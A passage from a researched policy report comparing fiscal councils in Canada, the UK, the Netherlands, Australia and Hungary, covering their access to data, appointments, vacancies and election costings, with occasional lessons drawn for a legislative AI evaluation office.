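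Harrington's reasoning favoured future officers more than the outcome did, because he said that an officer whose request was refused could ultimately go to court. But the officer would first need to make a specific request and get the refusal on record, and might also have to try the Librarian, the Speakers and the relevant committees. Harrington gave judgment on April 22, 2013, more than a year after the budget and after Page's term had ended, which is too long a wait for MPs who need figures before a vote.

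### What the 2017 reform changed

The Liberals promised in their 2015 election platform to make the officer "truly independent". Once in government, they rewrote the rules for the office through the *Budget Implementation Act, 2017, No. 1*.

| | Before 2017 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Library of Parliament | A separate office that the officer runs |
| Appointment | Cabinet alone | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders and with the approval of both chambers |
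| Term | Up to five years, renewable | Seven years, renewable up to 14 in total |
| Removal | Whenever the cabinet chooses | For cause, at the request of both chambers |
| Access | Financial or economic data in departments | Any information the mandate requires, in departments and state-owned corporations |
| Refusals | No procedure | The department gives written reasons, and the officer may notify the Speakers or a committee |

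The officer also became responsible for estimating the cost of parties' election promises on request. Departments can help if their minister agrees, but the minister may not then take part, and the officer may not tell the department which party asked.

The reform left large gaps in the office's right of access to information. The right does not cover cabinet confidences, personal information, legally privileged material, or information protected by certain other statutes, including taxpayers' records. The office complains that the government can therefore withhold its own cost estimates for bills before Parliament, which an independent costing should be compared with.

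Enforcement is still political. The Act sets no deadline for a reply and no penalty for refusing, and it does not mention the courts. It may also have made a court case harder to win, because Harrington distinguished the 1989 ruling partly on the ground that the budget officer's statute then provided no remedy. The officer can now notify the Speakers or a committee, a remedy that resembles the Auditor General's power to report refusals to the House. A government lawyer could argue that Parliament has chosen its remedy and that judges should not intervene. The officer could still rely on Harrington's other point, that the work is for an individual member.

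The political remedy can work. The Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer (2026) reports that it made 102 requests for information in 2025–26. It received full answers to 72, partial answers to 15 and no response to eight. For the other seven, the information did not exist or the holder could not disclose it.

The hardest cases again concerned spending cuts. In November 2025 five departments missed the office's deadline for details of savings announced in that year's budget. The office notified the Speakers, who put the notice before both chambers, and its officials raised the matter with a Commons committee. The departments then handed over the data. Page had struggled to get similar information 13 years earlier, so the new procedure was an improvement. But the office says the delay still prevented a timely analysis.

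### The OECD's review

Jason Jacques became interim Parliamentary Budget Officer in September 2025, and on his first day he commissioned the OECD to carry out the office's first external review. The reviewers included the head of Ontario's fiscal council, the first head of the fiscal council in Victoria, Australia, and a senior official from the Netherlands' economic forecasting bureau. In their findings, published in February 2026, they called the office non-partisan, credible and effective. Canada also ranks first on the OECD's index of how actively fiscal councils contribute to public debate. Because the reviewers were peers invited by the office itself, their criticisms may be more informative than their praise.

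The OECD's *The work of the Canadian Parliamentary Budget Officer* reports that the office has about 40 staff and an annual budget of C$7.87 million. Both have more than doubled since before the 2017 reform. The US Congressional Budget Office has nearly seven times as many staff. Parliamentarians send the Canadian office 11 to 48 research requests a year, mostly for help understanding government documents. Few of these requests lead to a published report. The office also publishes about 20 reports a year on its own initiative.

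Canada has no equivalent to the American rule that requires a cost estimate when a committee approves a bill. The officer estimates a proposal's cost on request or on the officer's own initiative. The office's influence therefore depends on the press and on MPs who use its work. In 2025–26 its staff appeared before parliamentary committees 23 times.

Demand for election costings has been higher. In 2019, parties had 120 days to submit proposals and obtained 200 costings. In the snap election of 2025, they had 35 days and obtained 92. The office published 60 of these after the parties announced the policies. The OECD suggested that Canada consider confidential costings between elections, as Australia allows, but warned that this would take staff away from other work for Parliament.

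The OECD recommended that the office be given a legal right to tax microdata (records of individual taxpayers) and that it sign standing data-access agreements with departments to replace the current informal arrangements. Jacques told MPs that such agreements already work well during election campaigns.

The reviewers were more critical of quality control. The office reviews its analysts' work in several stages, but the OECD found that this "does not fully safeguard against error". Staff were not always sure who was responsible for checking what, so some work got too much scrutiny and some too little. The OECD advised the office to publish a description of the review each type of report receives, to say in individual reports what outside review took place, and to consider a panel of expert advisers, which CBO has had for more than 40 years.

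Jacques accepted much of this. In January 2026 the office adopted its first written policy on correcting errors, after almost 20 years of publishing estimates. He was less willing to publish more technical detail for academics. He said that no parliamentarian had ever asked him for 600 lines of code, and that preparing it would delay reports that parliamentarians had asked for. CBO, which has a much larger staff, publishes some of its code. The trade-off is harder for a small office, but MPs who cannot check a model themselves rely on outsiders to do it.

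### Seven weeks without an officer

The OECD's first recommendation was about appointments, and a change of officer within days showed the need for it. Yves Giroux's seven-year term as officer ended on September 2, 2025. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates' *Evidence* (2026), Giroux learned in a phone call on his last day that the government would not renew his term. Jacques, one of his senior staff, had been asked to step in about 24 hours earlier.

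The 2017 reform requires both chambers to approve a permanent officer, but it lets the cabinet appoint "any person" on an interim basis for up to six months. Jacques, an interim appointee, had worked in the office under all three permanent officers, but MPs and their staff still asked him how well he knew the prime minister and whether he had donated to the Liberal Party. He said the method of appointment created an impression of partisanship.

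He also told reporters that he would apply for the permanent post, according to CFJC Today's *OECD criticizes Ottawa over 'persistent delays' in appointing new budget officer*. For six months, he was assessing the finances of a government that would decide whether to nominate him. No officer should have to face that conflict, although it does not seem to have made him timid, since his office gave the government only about a 7.5 per cent chance of meeting one of its deficit targets.

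In November 2025 the Commons committee asked to have its members interview candidates. According to Kelly Block, the Conservative who proposed this, the prime minister's office replied that it did not feel bound by the request and had to protect applicants' confidentiality. On February 26, 2026, four days before his term ended, Jacques told the committee that he had heard nothing about a successor.

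The chair asked what would happen if nobody was in the post. Jacques explained that the Act gives several powers to the officer personally, including publishing reports, accepting requests from parliamentarians and committees, and requesting information from departments. Without an officer, he said, there would be "no legal ability to publish a report". The Act supports him, since the only powers it lists for delegation are those to sign contracts, hire staff and bring in technical experts.

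Jacques's term expired at 5 p.m. on March 2. The next day, the Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer announced in its *Operational Update During Parliamentary Budget Officer Vacancy* (2026) that it would not publish new reports or take on new requests, although work on existing files would continue. Mark Mahabir, a director general and the office's chief lawyer, kept the staff working. The office still had its budget, its models and about 40 employees, but it could not report its findings to Parliament for 51 days.

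The vacancy came at a bad time. The government had presented its main spending estimates on the day Jacques testified, and departments' plans were due within two weeks. These were the first detailed documents MPs would see after a budget that, by Jacques's account, involved C$60 billion in cuts. There is no evidence that ministers left the post empty to avoid scrutiny, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the cabinet, said a selection process was under way. But a government that wanted to silence the office could have achieved the same result by delaying the appointment.

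The change to the law would be easy to draft. The OECD wants the law to require timely appointments and cross-party backing for interim officers, and to rule out second terms, because the prospect of one can give an officer a reason to please the government. Scherie Nicol, who led the review, told the committee that Portugal's law sets a date for choosing a new head before the old one leaves, and that in Ontario a member of the office's own staff takes over if no one is appointed in time. In the United States, CBO's director can stay on until a successor arrives. A law creating a legislative AI evaluation office could give powers to the office itself and name a deputy to exercise them when the top post is empty.

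By the end of March the government had nominated Annette Ryan. *A New Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Chance for Renewal* (Lewis, 2026) describes her as a long-time federal public servant. The Commons approved her appointment by 164 votes to 153, according to the RefDesk blog post *Annette Ryan Is Canada's New Parliamentary Budget Officer*. The law requires the government to consult the other party leaders but not to win their support, so a narrow majority was enough. Ryan took office on April 22. In September her office reported that the government was defining some types of spending inconsistently in its new budget framework, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Definitions in Ottawa's budget framework are inconsistent* (2026). Jacques had raised similar objections before her.

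## The UK Office for Budget Responsibility

The American and Canadian governments write their own budget forecasts, and in each country an office in the legislature publishes separate ones. In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) writes the only official forecast. The OBR does not clearly belong to either the government or Parliament. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, funds it, and officials in government departments produce much of the detail in its forecasts. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, chooses its leaders, but a committee of MPs can reject them. The OBR answers to both the Chancellor and Parliament.

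Until 2010 the Treasury made the forecasts and the Chancellor signed them off. The Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* describes those forecasts as consistently over-optimistic. The Conservatives promised an independent forecaster in their 2010 manifesto, and George Osborne set up the OBR soon after becoming Chancellor that May. At first it borrowed most of its staff from the Treasury. According to City AM's *MPs warn over Osborne watchdog*, the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the department, wanted the OBR to become a separate legal body that appointed its own staff.

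### The 2011 Act

The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* made the OBR a separate body with a duty to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. The three members of its Budget Responsibility Committee are responsible for its forecasts. The Chancellor appoints them, usually for five years, and each can serve at most two terms. The Treasury Committee can veto any appointment or dismissal, a power it has over no other public body.

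A Chancellor therefore cannot simply dismiss a forecaster for giving bad news, as a Canadian cabinet could before 2017. But the governing party normally has a majority on the committee. In September 2026, seven of the committee's 11 members were from the governing Labour Party, so it could use its veto only if some Labour MPs agreed.

The 2011 Act also gives the OBR a right of access to all the government information it reasonably needs, and lets it require officials to explain that information. The right covers only what ministers and departments hold, and any other law that restricts disclosure overrides it. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) states that the OBR received everything it asked for in preparing the October forecast. The legal right is probably only part of the reason. The Treasury needs the forecast to present a Budget, so withholding data would delay its own work.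 Canadian departments have no such incentive to answer their budget officer's requests.

The OBR has about 50 permanent staff. Its budget is £6.37 million a year until 2027–28, with no increase for inflation, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). The Treasury also provides the OBR's payroll, personnel services and computer network. The three-year settlement gives the OBR some protection, because a Chancellor who disliked one forecast would find it harder to cut funding for the next. A minister told MPs that the budget had risen by 45 per cent since 2021–22, according to Westminster Brief's *OBR*.

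### How the official forecast is made

The Chancellor sets the government's fiscal rules, which are targets for borrowing and debt, and the OBR's forecast determines whether the government is on course to meet them. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) names only two other countries, Belgium and the Netherlands, where an independent body produces the official fiscal forecast. Torsten Bell, a Treasury minister, told the committee that the OBR's role was unique because, in his view, the Dutch body supplies only the economic forecast. The Chancellor can legally reject the OBR's figures, but Bell said that every government had accepted them.

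For the Budget of October 28, 2026, the work went back and forth between the OBR and the Treasury for more than three months:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 20 | The OBR gives the incoming Chancellor a first assessment |
| September 18 | The OBR sends the Chancellor its baseline forecast |
| September 25 | The Treasury sends the first version of its policy package |
| October 2 | The OBR returns an early estimate of the package's effects |
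| October 9 | The Treasury settles the policies large enough to affect the economy |
| October 20 | The Treasury sends its remaining decisions |
| October 22 | The OBR finishes the forecast, and the Chancellor and named advisers receive a near-final draft |

The OBR forecasts wages, prices, unemployment and interest rates itself. It then gives those figures to the tax authority, the benefits department and others, whose analysts run their own models to estimate each tax and type of spending. OBR staff question the results and often ask for changes. Departments also draft costings of new policies, and the OBR checks and certifies these costings.

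This closeness to government lets about 50 people cover a budget of more than £1 trillion a year. They also see policies weeks before MPs do, so Parliament gets an independent estimate on the day of the announcement. In the United States, hundreds of bills were waiting for an estimate in autumn 2026. However, an office that relies on a department's model can challenge the model's assumptions more easily than it can find a fault inside the model. An AI evaluation body based on the OBR would have the same problem if developers ran the tests on their own models.

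Late decisions are another risk. In October 2026 the government changed one measure after the deadline for certifying costings, so the OBR had to publish the government's estimate without certifying it. Two other measures changed too late to be reflected in the economic forecast, although the OBR said the difference would have been small.

Regular contact also gives ministers a chance to apply pressure. Internal emails showed that Treasury officials and Danny Alexander, the department's second most senior minister from 2010 to 2015, had tried to influence an OBR report. The Independent's *Hands off the OBR, ministers and Treasury officials told* reported that the OBR changed the report, and that MPs then told the government to stop interfering. In 2016 the Treasury Committee gave little weight to a review of the OBR by a senior Treasury official because, as Wired-Gov's *Reviewing the Office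 for Budget Responsibility report* sets out, he answered to ministers and would have found it difficult to disagree with them. Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch forecasting body, led the most recent review, in 2025. The OBR now publishes a log of its substantive contact with ministers and their advisers, and says it came under no pressure over the October 2026 forecast.

The OBR must also stay silent about its forecasts while it prepares them. Before the November 2025 Budget, the press speculated for weeks about how far a lower productivity forecast had damaged the public finances. The OBR had lowered its estimate of productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year, but higher wages and inflation were also bringing in more tax. Critics accused the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, of stressing the productivity forecast and leaving out the extra tax. The OBR knew about both, but corrected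 what it called misconceptions only after the Budget, in a letter to the Treasury Committee. It does not intend to send such letters routinely. The Treasury wants early forecasts kept private so that ministers can consider their options, but this can leave the public misinformed even when the OBR has the facts.

The OBR's forecast errors have been smaller on average than the Treasury's were in the decade before 2010, and its forecasts of growth and borrowing have been about as accurate as the average outside forecast. But for years it overestimated productivity growth. Taking forecasts away from ministers removed a political reason for optimism, but economists can still be too optimistic for other reasons.

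### September 2022

On September 23, 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng, Chancellor in Liz Truss's new government, announced tax cuts that would eventually cost about £45 billion a year. The OBR had said it was ready to provide a forecast, but Kwarteng did not ask for one, so investors and MPs had no official estimate of how the cuts would affect borrowing over the following years.

Investors sold pounds and British government bonds, known as gilts. When the price of a gilt falls, its yield rises, and the government must pay more to borrow. The pound fell to a record low of about $1.03 on September 26. Some pension funds had borrowed to increase their exposure to gilts. As prices fell, they had to sell assets to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England began buying long-term gilts on September 28 to stop this cycle. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on October 14, his successor reversed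 most of the tax cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on October 20.

The Institute for Government argued that going ahead without a forecast had undermined the credibility of Britain's economic institutions. That is plausible, but nobody can say how much of the market reaction it explains. The tax cuts were large, and the government was already borrowing heavily to subsidise energy bills. Central banks around the world were raising interest rates, and the Bank of England had confirmed its plan to sell gilts the day before Kwarteng spoke. The government had also dismissed the Treasury's most senior official, and Kwarteng soon hinted at more tax cuts.

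A forecast would not itself have made the package cheaper. It might have persuaded Kwarteng to shrink it, or it might have alarmed investors by showing how much debt would rise. On September 26 the Treasury promised an OBR forecast for November, but gilt prices kept falling until the Bank of England stepped in. The missing forecast was therefore probably not the main problem, although promising one for two months later was a poor substitute for publishing it. The episode is weak evidence about whether fiscal councils generally lower borrowing costs.

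Labour responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Full Fact's *Have changes to the role of the OBR been set out in law?* explains that the Treasury must now request an OBR report before a minister announces any "fiscally significant" measure, or combination of measures, to the House of Commons. The OBR can produce an assessment even if the Chancellor does not request one. The Act exempts temporary measures that respond to an emergency.

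A Chancellor can no longer avoid an assessment of a large measure by not requesting one. The rule applies to measures that cost at least 1 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in any year, or about £31 billion at today's prices. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have exceeded this threshold, but a £25 billion package would not. The threshold is in the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which the Treasury writes. The rule is also only procedural, so a government that receives a bad forecast can still go ahead.

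### The forecast that came out early

The OBR normally publishes its forecast when the Chancellor finishes the Budget speech, because the contents can move markets. On November 26, 2025, the forecast became accessible at 11:35 a.m., almost an hour before Chancellor Rachel Reeves was due to speak. Reuters began reporting the figures six minutes later. The BBC (2025) also found the document by guessing its web address, and had reported almost the whole Budget before she began speaking.

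The OBR's web developer had uploaded the file to an area of the website that everyone involved believed was private. But an add-on to the site's software created a public link to the file, and the server did not block people from opening files directly. The address was easy to guess because it followed the same pattern as those of earlier reports. Staff struggled to remove the file because the site was overloaded, and another company's servers also held copies.

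The OBR's two non-executive members, Sarah Hogg and Susan Rice, led a rapid inquiry with help from Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre. On December 1 they called the incident the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history, but found no evidence of a hostile attack or a deliberate leak. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, took full responsibility and resigned that day.

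The inquiry had counted 43 downloads. The NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) used fuller records and found at least 24,701, nearly all after the media had begun reporting the contents. It also found that someone had very probably used software to try the address repeatedly since the previous afternoon. The March 2025 forecast had been exposed in the same way, and the NCSC found 16 early downloads of it. The NCSC could not check earlier forecasts because the records no longer existed.

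The OBR had kept its own website partly to show its independence from the government. But it was too small to afford the security its market-sensitive documents needed, so the Treasury published its March 2026 forecast on the government's main website. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) correctly says that this gives the Treasury no extra information, since the Treasury sees the forecast before publication anyway. However, the OBR still relied on the department whose plans it assesses to publish that forecast.

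The Treasury did not start recruiting a new chair until February 20, 2026. On June 23 Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, according to Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026). The Treasury Committee approved him in July, but complained that the Treasury had taken more than six months to nominate anyone and then wanted a quick decision.

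The OBR kept working while it had no chair. Its two remaining leaders, David Miles and Tom Josephs, published the March forecast on schedule. A Treasury official told MPs that the 2011 Act expressly allows the committee to operate with a vacancy, although the MP John Grady doubted that Parliament had meant it to go without a chair for so long. In Canada, where the law gives key powers to one person, a shorter vacancy stopped the budget office from publishing.

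### Does the forecaster narrow democratic choice?

Louise Haigh, a Labour MP and former cabinet minister, has called the OBR an "unelected institution dictating the limits of government ambition". In *The OBR is throttling Britain's economy* (Haigh, 2026), she argues that its five-year forecasts favour spending cuts. A cut saves money immediately, while much of the benefit of spending on early-years services or skills training comes after the forecast ends. A Chancellor who needs to meet the fiscal rules therefore has a reason to choose the cut, even if it costs more in the long run. Haigh would keep the OBR but have it produce ten-year forecasts at each Budget.

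The OBR's defenders usually reply that governments set the fiscal rules. Chancellors have rewritten them repeatedly since 2010, and Hughes told the House of Lords that the current ones were among the loosest Britain had ever had, according to City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves' fiscal rules*. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* says ministers can adopt a policy whether or not the OBR counts its benefits. Bell told MPs that the real limits on the government are high debt and rising interest rates, and abolishing the OBR would not change either.

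Haigh also overstates her case when she writes that only spending cuts count as savings. The OBR counts tax rises too, and in March 2025 it included the effects of planning reforms on growth. But since November 2025 it has generally included such effects only if it expects a policy to change the economy's potential output by at least 0.1 per cent by the end of the forecast period. A reform with smaller or slower benefits may appear in the forecast only as a cost, which supports her narrower point.

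The reply is weaker when a Chancellor leaves little room for error. In October 2026 the OBR forecast that the government would meet its main borrowing rule with £15 billion to spare. It also estimated that productivity growth half a percentage point lower than expected could add £40 billion to borrowing. A reasonable change in one uncertain judgement could therefore wipe out the margin and force a Chancellor who wanted to keep the rule to raise taxes or cut spending.

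Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that these swings are mostly random and that governments respond by wastefully cutting and restoring investment again and again. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, blames Chancellors for choosing "razor-thin margins". Chancellors do choose their margins, but once they have chosen thin ones, forecasting errors affect policy. The forecasts also influence how officials work. Helen Miller of the Institute for Fiscal Studies told a Lords inquiry that officials spend too much time trying to get a good score from the OBR instead of designing the best policy, according to Care England's *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025).

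In September 2026 the Treasury Committee rejected calls for fundamental reform. Its *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) urges politicians not to blame the forecaster for difficult decisions about tight public finances. It also recommends an additional ten-year forecast, much as Haigh had proposed, but the government would still use the five-year forecast to test its fiscal rules. Ministers could then point to an investment's later benefits, but they would have the same incentive to cut the investment when money was short.

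The Act and the Charter bar the OBR from considering alternative policies, so it can tell MPs that a plan breaks the rules but cannot show them other plans that would comply. John Glen, a Conservative MP, asked Bell whether the OBR should also assess opposition parties' policies, as Australia's budget office does. Bell said no, because a party might spend an election campaign calling the OBR liars and then have to base its first Budget on the OBR's forecast.

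## Services to every party: the Netherlands and Australia

Fiscal councils in the Netherlands and Australia routinely estimate the cost of opposition parties' policies, which the British government does not want the OBR to do. This service gives every party a practical reason to want the councils to survive. Opposition parties have few resources of their own for this work, while a governing party can use civil servants, but most governing parties can expect to be in opposition again.

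### A forecaster inside a ministry

The Dutch fiscal council is CPB, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis. It is formally part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, so it looks less independent than the OBR. Laura van Geest, who used to run CPB, described its work to the British Treasury Committee in May 2026. The Dutch government must use CPB's forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates, but it makes its own forecast of the budget. CPB also publishes a budget forecast, and the two usually differ only slightly.

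Van Geest thought this made her job easier than running the OBR. CPB's budget forecast is not the official one, so ministers have less reason to blame CPB when money is short. CPB also leaves judgements to others. If the spending ceiling is 200 and the government plans to spend 202, CPB reports the 202. The Council of State, a separate advisory body, then judges whether the excess is acceptable.

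These arrangements protect CPB from some political arguments, but they do little for an opposition party. The analysis of election manifestos does more, because it lets each party see how CPB treats it. Governing and opposition parties follow the same rules, and their results appear side by side in one publication, so rival parties could check the figures for signs that CPB favoured the minister. This is probably a large part of why CPB's place in a ministry has not ruined its reputation.

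### From manifesto to measures

CPB has analysed manifestos since 1986, when it took three parties' plans from their manifestos and published 25 pages on them. Parties take part voluntarily. CPB's evaluation of its 2021 exercise, *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), found that participating parties had always held at least 80 per cent of the seats in the lower house.

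CPB analyses the specific measures each party submits, not its manifesto. In 2025 the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA proposed raising the minimum wage by 5.7 per cent and linking benefits to it, which CPB estimated would cost €5.3 billion in 2030. CPB's 308-page *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025, roughly "choices mapped out") lists every measure from ten parties.

The work takes months. In 2021 CPB had three months to analyse 1,457 measures. Each party dealt with a single contact person, and CPB made a rough check of whether each measure was legal and workable. The shortened process before the snap election of November 2023 still took 11 weeks. CPB's *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) set August 21 as the deadline for parties to submit their measures, September 26 as the date they would receive their budget results, and November 8 as the publication date.

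CPB keeps its discussions with each party confidential until publication. Parties can change their plans after seeing the first results. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* justifies this on the grounds that parties have no economic models of their own.

The published analysis covers public finances, employment, household purchasing power and poverty, among other subjects. It shows the effects of each party's plans both with and without the baseline. In 2025, CPB expected health spending to rise by €16.1 billion by 2030 under existing policy, and by €6.4 billion under the plans of the centre-right VVD. Voters could see both the increase under the VVD's plans and the saving of almost €10 billion against the baseline.

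The results are a better guide to what parties want than to what they would achieve, and CPB warns readers not to treat them as forecasts. *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) explains that CPB makes parties comparable by assuming that all measures start in the same year and take effect at the same pace. The 2025 edition also largely ignored practical obstacles, although CPB acknowledged that some plans would be impossible to carry out within one term of government.

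Dutch parties have to form coalitions, and the analysis gives negotiators a list of measures with estimated costs. Van Geest said that most parties in the current government had taken part and had found it easier to compromise than the parties in the previous government, only one of which had taken part. This compares only two governments, whose members also differed in other ways, but it is easier to trade one policy for another when both sides accept the estimated cost of each. After the 2025 election, CPB and PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, also examined the coalition agreement at the request of the parties forming the new government (*Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030*, 2026).

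Between elections, CPB publishes booklets called *Promising Policies*, which list possible measures and their likely effects. For example, a party that wants more people to work can compare several tax changes. Van Geest said the trick was to include something for every type of party. By 2021 the series contained about 550 measures, and more than a third of them appeared in that year's manifesto analysis. CPB can therefore influence policy without recommending any option.

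### Replacing decimals with arrows

In 2021 CPB began to show some long-term effects as arrows instead of numbers. One reason was to discourage gaming, which here means designing policies to exploit unrealistic features of a model. Most of the people whom Overvest and colleagues interviewed considered the arrows an improvement. In 2025 CPB extended them to an overview chart that included the budget balance and economic growth. It published the thresholds for five indicators, measured as changes from the baseline:

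| Indicator | Sideways arrow | One arrow up | Two arrows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance in 2030, % of GDP | Within 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 higher | At least 0.8 higher |
| Government debt in 2060, % of GDP | Within 10 | 10 to 30 lower | At least 30 lower |
| Average economic growth, % | Within 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 higher | At least 0.4 higher |
| Average change in median purchasing power, % | Within 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 higher | At least 1.5 higher |
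| Hours worked in the long run, % | Within 1 | 1 to 3 higher | At least 3 higher |

A party whose plans would improve the budget balance by 0.29 per cent of GDP gets a sideways arrow on the chart. If it finds a little more money and reaches 0.31 per cent, the arrow points up. Hardly anyone would notice this difference in a table of decimals, but the arrows make it look like a change from no improvement to a real one.

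Van Geest told the British MPs that parties had soon realised how small a change would turn an arrow. She was arguing against a proposal to use traffic lights in Britain's fiscal framework, and said that the Dutch chart had "looked lovely" but any such system would be manipulated. She did not name a party or a measure, and by then she ran the Dutch financial markets regulator, so it is unclear how much the parties changed. CPB also published the numbers behind these five indicators, which made it easier to spot when a plan had only just passed a threshold. For housing supply, education levels, climate and nitrogen, it gave only qualitative results.

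Overvest and colleagues point out that if the model describes the economy well, a party that adjusts its plan to get better results has also improved its policies. The adjustment is harmful when it exploits an error in the model. Some interviewees also said that parties submitted measures they did not really support, or left out ones they did. Journalists and party members can compare the submitted measures with the manifesto, which limits this but does not prevent it.

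An AI evaluation that reported only "safe" or "unsafe" would give developers a similar incentive to do just enough to pass. Publishing the score as well would at least show how close the result was to the threshold.

*De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA*, an opinion article in Wynia's Week, argues that CPB helps left-wing parties by assuming the same underlying growth trend whatever a party proposes. This assumption makes the parties easier to compare, but a party that expects its policies to raise the trend will think it unfair. In the 2022 evaluation, parties complained that CPB was too strict about which measures were workable, while ministries said it was sometimes too generous. The evaluation's findings were generally favourable, but they should be read with some caution because CPB's own staff carried it out and all seven parties they interviewed had taken part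 in the exercise. CPB also invited three parties that had declined to take part, but interviewed none of them.

### Confidential costings in Australia

Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office belongs to the legislature. Parkinson (2026), a former head of the Australian Treasury, sets out its history in *Independent post-election review of the Parliamentary Budget Office 2025-26*. In 2005 Julia Gillard, then an opposition spokeswoman, argued that all members should have fair access to budget projections. After the 2010 election she was prime minister without a majority, and the members whose votes she needed made a budget office one of their conditions for supporting her. The office opened in 2012.

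Any member of either chamber can ask for a costing. For most of the parliamentary term, the office keeps the request and its answer confidential unless the member who asked decides to publish them. Government departments supply data but may not tell ministers' offices about the requests. Freedom of information law does not apply to the office. When it has a backlog, the office handles requests from non-government parties first, because government members can turn to the public service.

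Members cannot use the service to attack each other. The office will not cost a policy in a rival's name unless the rival takes part. A member who wants a similar policy costed has to present it as their own and supply the details.

The OECD reports that the office completed around 1,100 costings in the 12 months before the May 2025 election, the vast majority of them confidential. Its 25 analysts spent at least two-thirds of their time on confidential work. Parkinson found that members valued the service but often waited longer than the official figures suggested. The office reported a median of 15 working days per item in 2024–25, excluding time when it had put a request on hold. With that time included, the median was 22 days. Some members called the office a "black box" because they could not tell when an answer would come or how the analysts had reached it.

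Once an election campaign begins, parties can request costings only of policies they have already announced, and the office must publish the results. No party made such a request in the 2022 or 2025 campaign, evidently because parties prefer to see the figure before voters do.

### The compulsory report after the election

After each election, the office must publish the cost of the promises made by every party with at least five members of parliament, whether or not the party asked it for help. Smaller parties and independents can choose to be included. The report is due 30 days after the caretaker period ends or seven days before the new parliament first sits, whichever is later. The caretaker period covers the campaign and lasts until the result is clear or a new government takes office. The head of the office decides which announcements were specific and large enough to count.

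The Parliamentary Budget Office (2025) included a record 601 commitments in its latest report. The report and its supporting documents ran to more than 2,500 pages but received little public attention. Parkinson thinks the report is more useful before it comes out, because parties know the office will publish the cost of their promises and so have a reason to get them costed early. He also found that election campaigns now involve less argument about costs, which fits his explanation, though he did not test what would have happened without the report.

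The report can still cause disputes. In 2025 the opposition Coalition of Liberals and Nationals promised to shrink the public service. The law requires the office to use the government's latest forecasts as its baseline, and the office inferred from them that staff numbers would fall by 22,500 anyway. This reduced the saving it could credit to the Coalition. The Coalition called the baseline "fictitious" because ministers had publicly rejected such cuts. The office had followed the law, but an opposition party has reason to complain when its savings depend on what its opponents put in their budget.

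### What the public gets

Public money pays for confidential costings that help parties prepare for elections. The OECD warns that parties may release these costings when it suits them, with little oversight of how they describe the results. A party can request costings of several versions of a policy and publish only the cheapest. But if every draft costing were published, parties would be less likely to request one before committing to a policy, and would keep some bad ideas they might otherwise have dropped privately. Secrecy is therefore easier to defend for a draft than for a policy the party has announced.

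Australia's national rules do not make this distinction before polling day, but some states come closer. The New South Wales budget office publishes costings and statements of their total budget impact before the election. Victoria's budget office publishes weekly lists of parties' promises. Parkinson suggested that the national office explore weekly lists too, but found no agreement on publishing its full report before the vote. A legislative AI evaluation office could keep its advice on a draft bill confidential and publish it when the member introduced the bill.

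A costing can also look like approval. People told the OECD's reviewers in Canada that costing part of a party's platform might appear to give the whole platform a "stamp of approval", and people in Britain told van Geest's review that costing manifestos would make the OBR seem more partisan. One Australian member told Parkinson that releasing a policy with a costing "gives me additional credibility", although the office had checked only what the policy would cost. The same member said the office's existence "holds me to a higher standard". Both can be true, because a member who wants the credibility must first work out the policy's details.

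The office's omissions can also affect policy. It normally excludes effects on the wider economy, such as extra investment after a cut in company tax, because they are uncertain and a small staff cannot model them well. One person told Parkinson that leaving them out discouraged parties from promising measures to increase growth. Parkinson recommended no change, partly because estimating these effects would draw the office into political arguments. Fewer than 1 per cent of costings from the 2022–25 parliament needed reissuing because of the office's own errors, but after the 2022 election several departments found that it had badly underestimated what they would need to carry out Labor's promises.

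Governments of both main parties have increased the office's funding, Labor in 2013 and the Coalition in 2019, which is better evidence of lasting support than praise from members. But funding has not grown in real terms since then, even though members sent the office almost 3,000 requests in the 2022–25 parliament, more than in any earlier one. The office has to compete with other public bodies for money and has no minister to argue its case. Parkinson recommended a permanent increase and warned that without one, members would get slower and poorer help.

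## Hungary's Fiscal Council and how councils are removed

The Dutch and Australian councils have worked under governments of different parties, but Hungary's first Fiscal Council did not survive its first change of government. Parliament unanimously elected its three members to nine-year terms in February 2009. By the end of 2010, a new majority had taken away the council's funding, staff and most of its mandate.

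The fullest account is in *Independent Fiscal Institutions: Developing Good Practices* (Kopits 2011), by the council's former chair, the economist George Kopits. He wrote it within a year of losing the post, so he is not a neutral source, but the Hungarian government also published its side.

### The 2008 law

Hungarian governments tended to overspend before elections, and in 2006 the deficit reached nearly 10 per cent of GDP, the highest in the European Union. In October 2008 the government lost access to the bond market and turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the EU for support. The finance minister had already held 18 meetings with the other parties about new budget rules and a fiscal council, with little result. Parliament passed the law establishing both that November as part of the rescue programme, but Fidesz, the main opposition party, did not support it.

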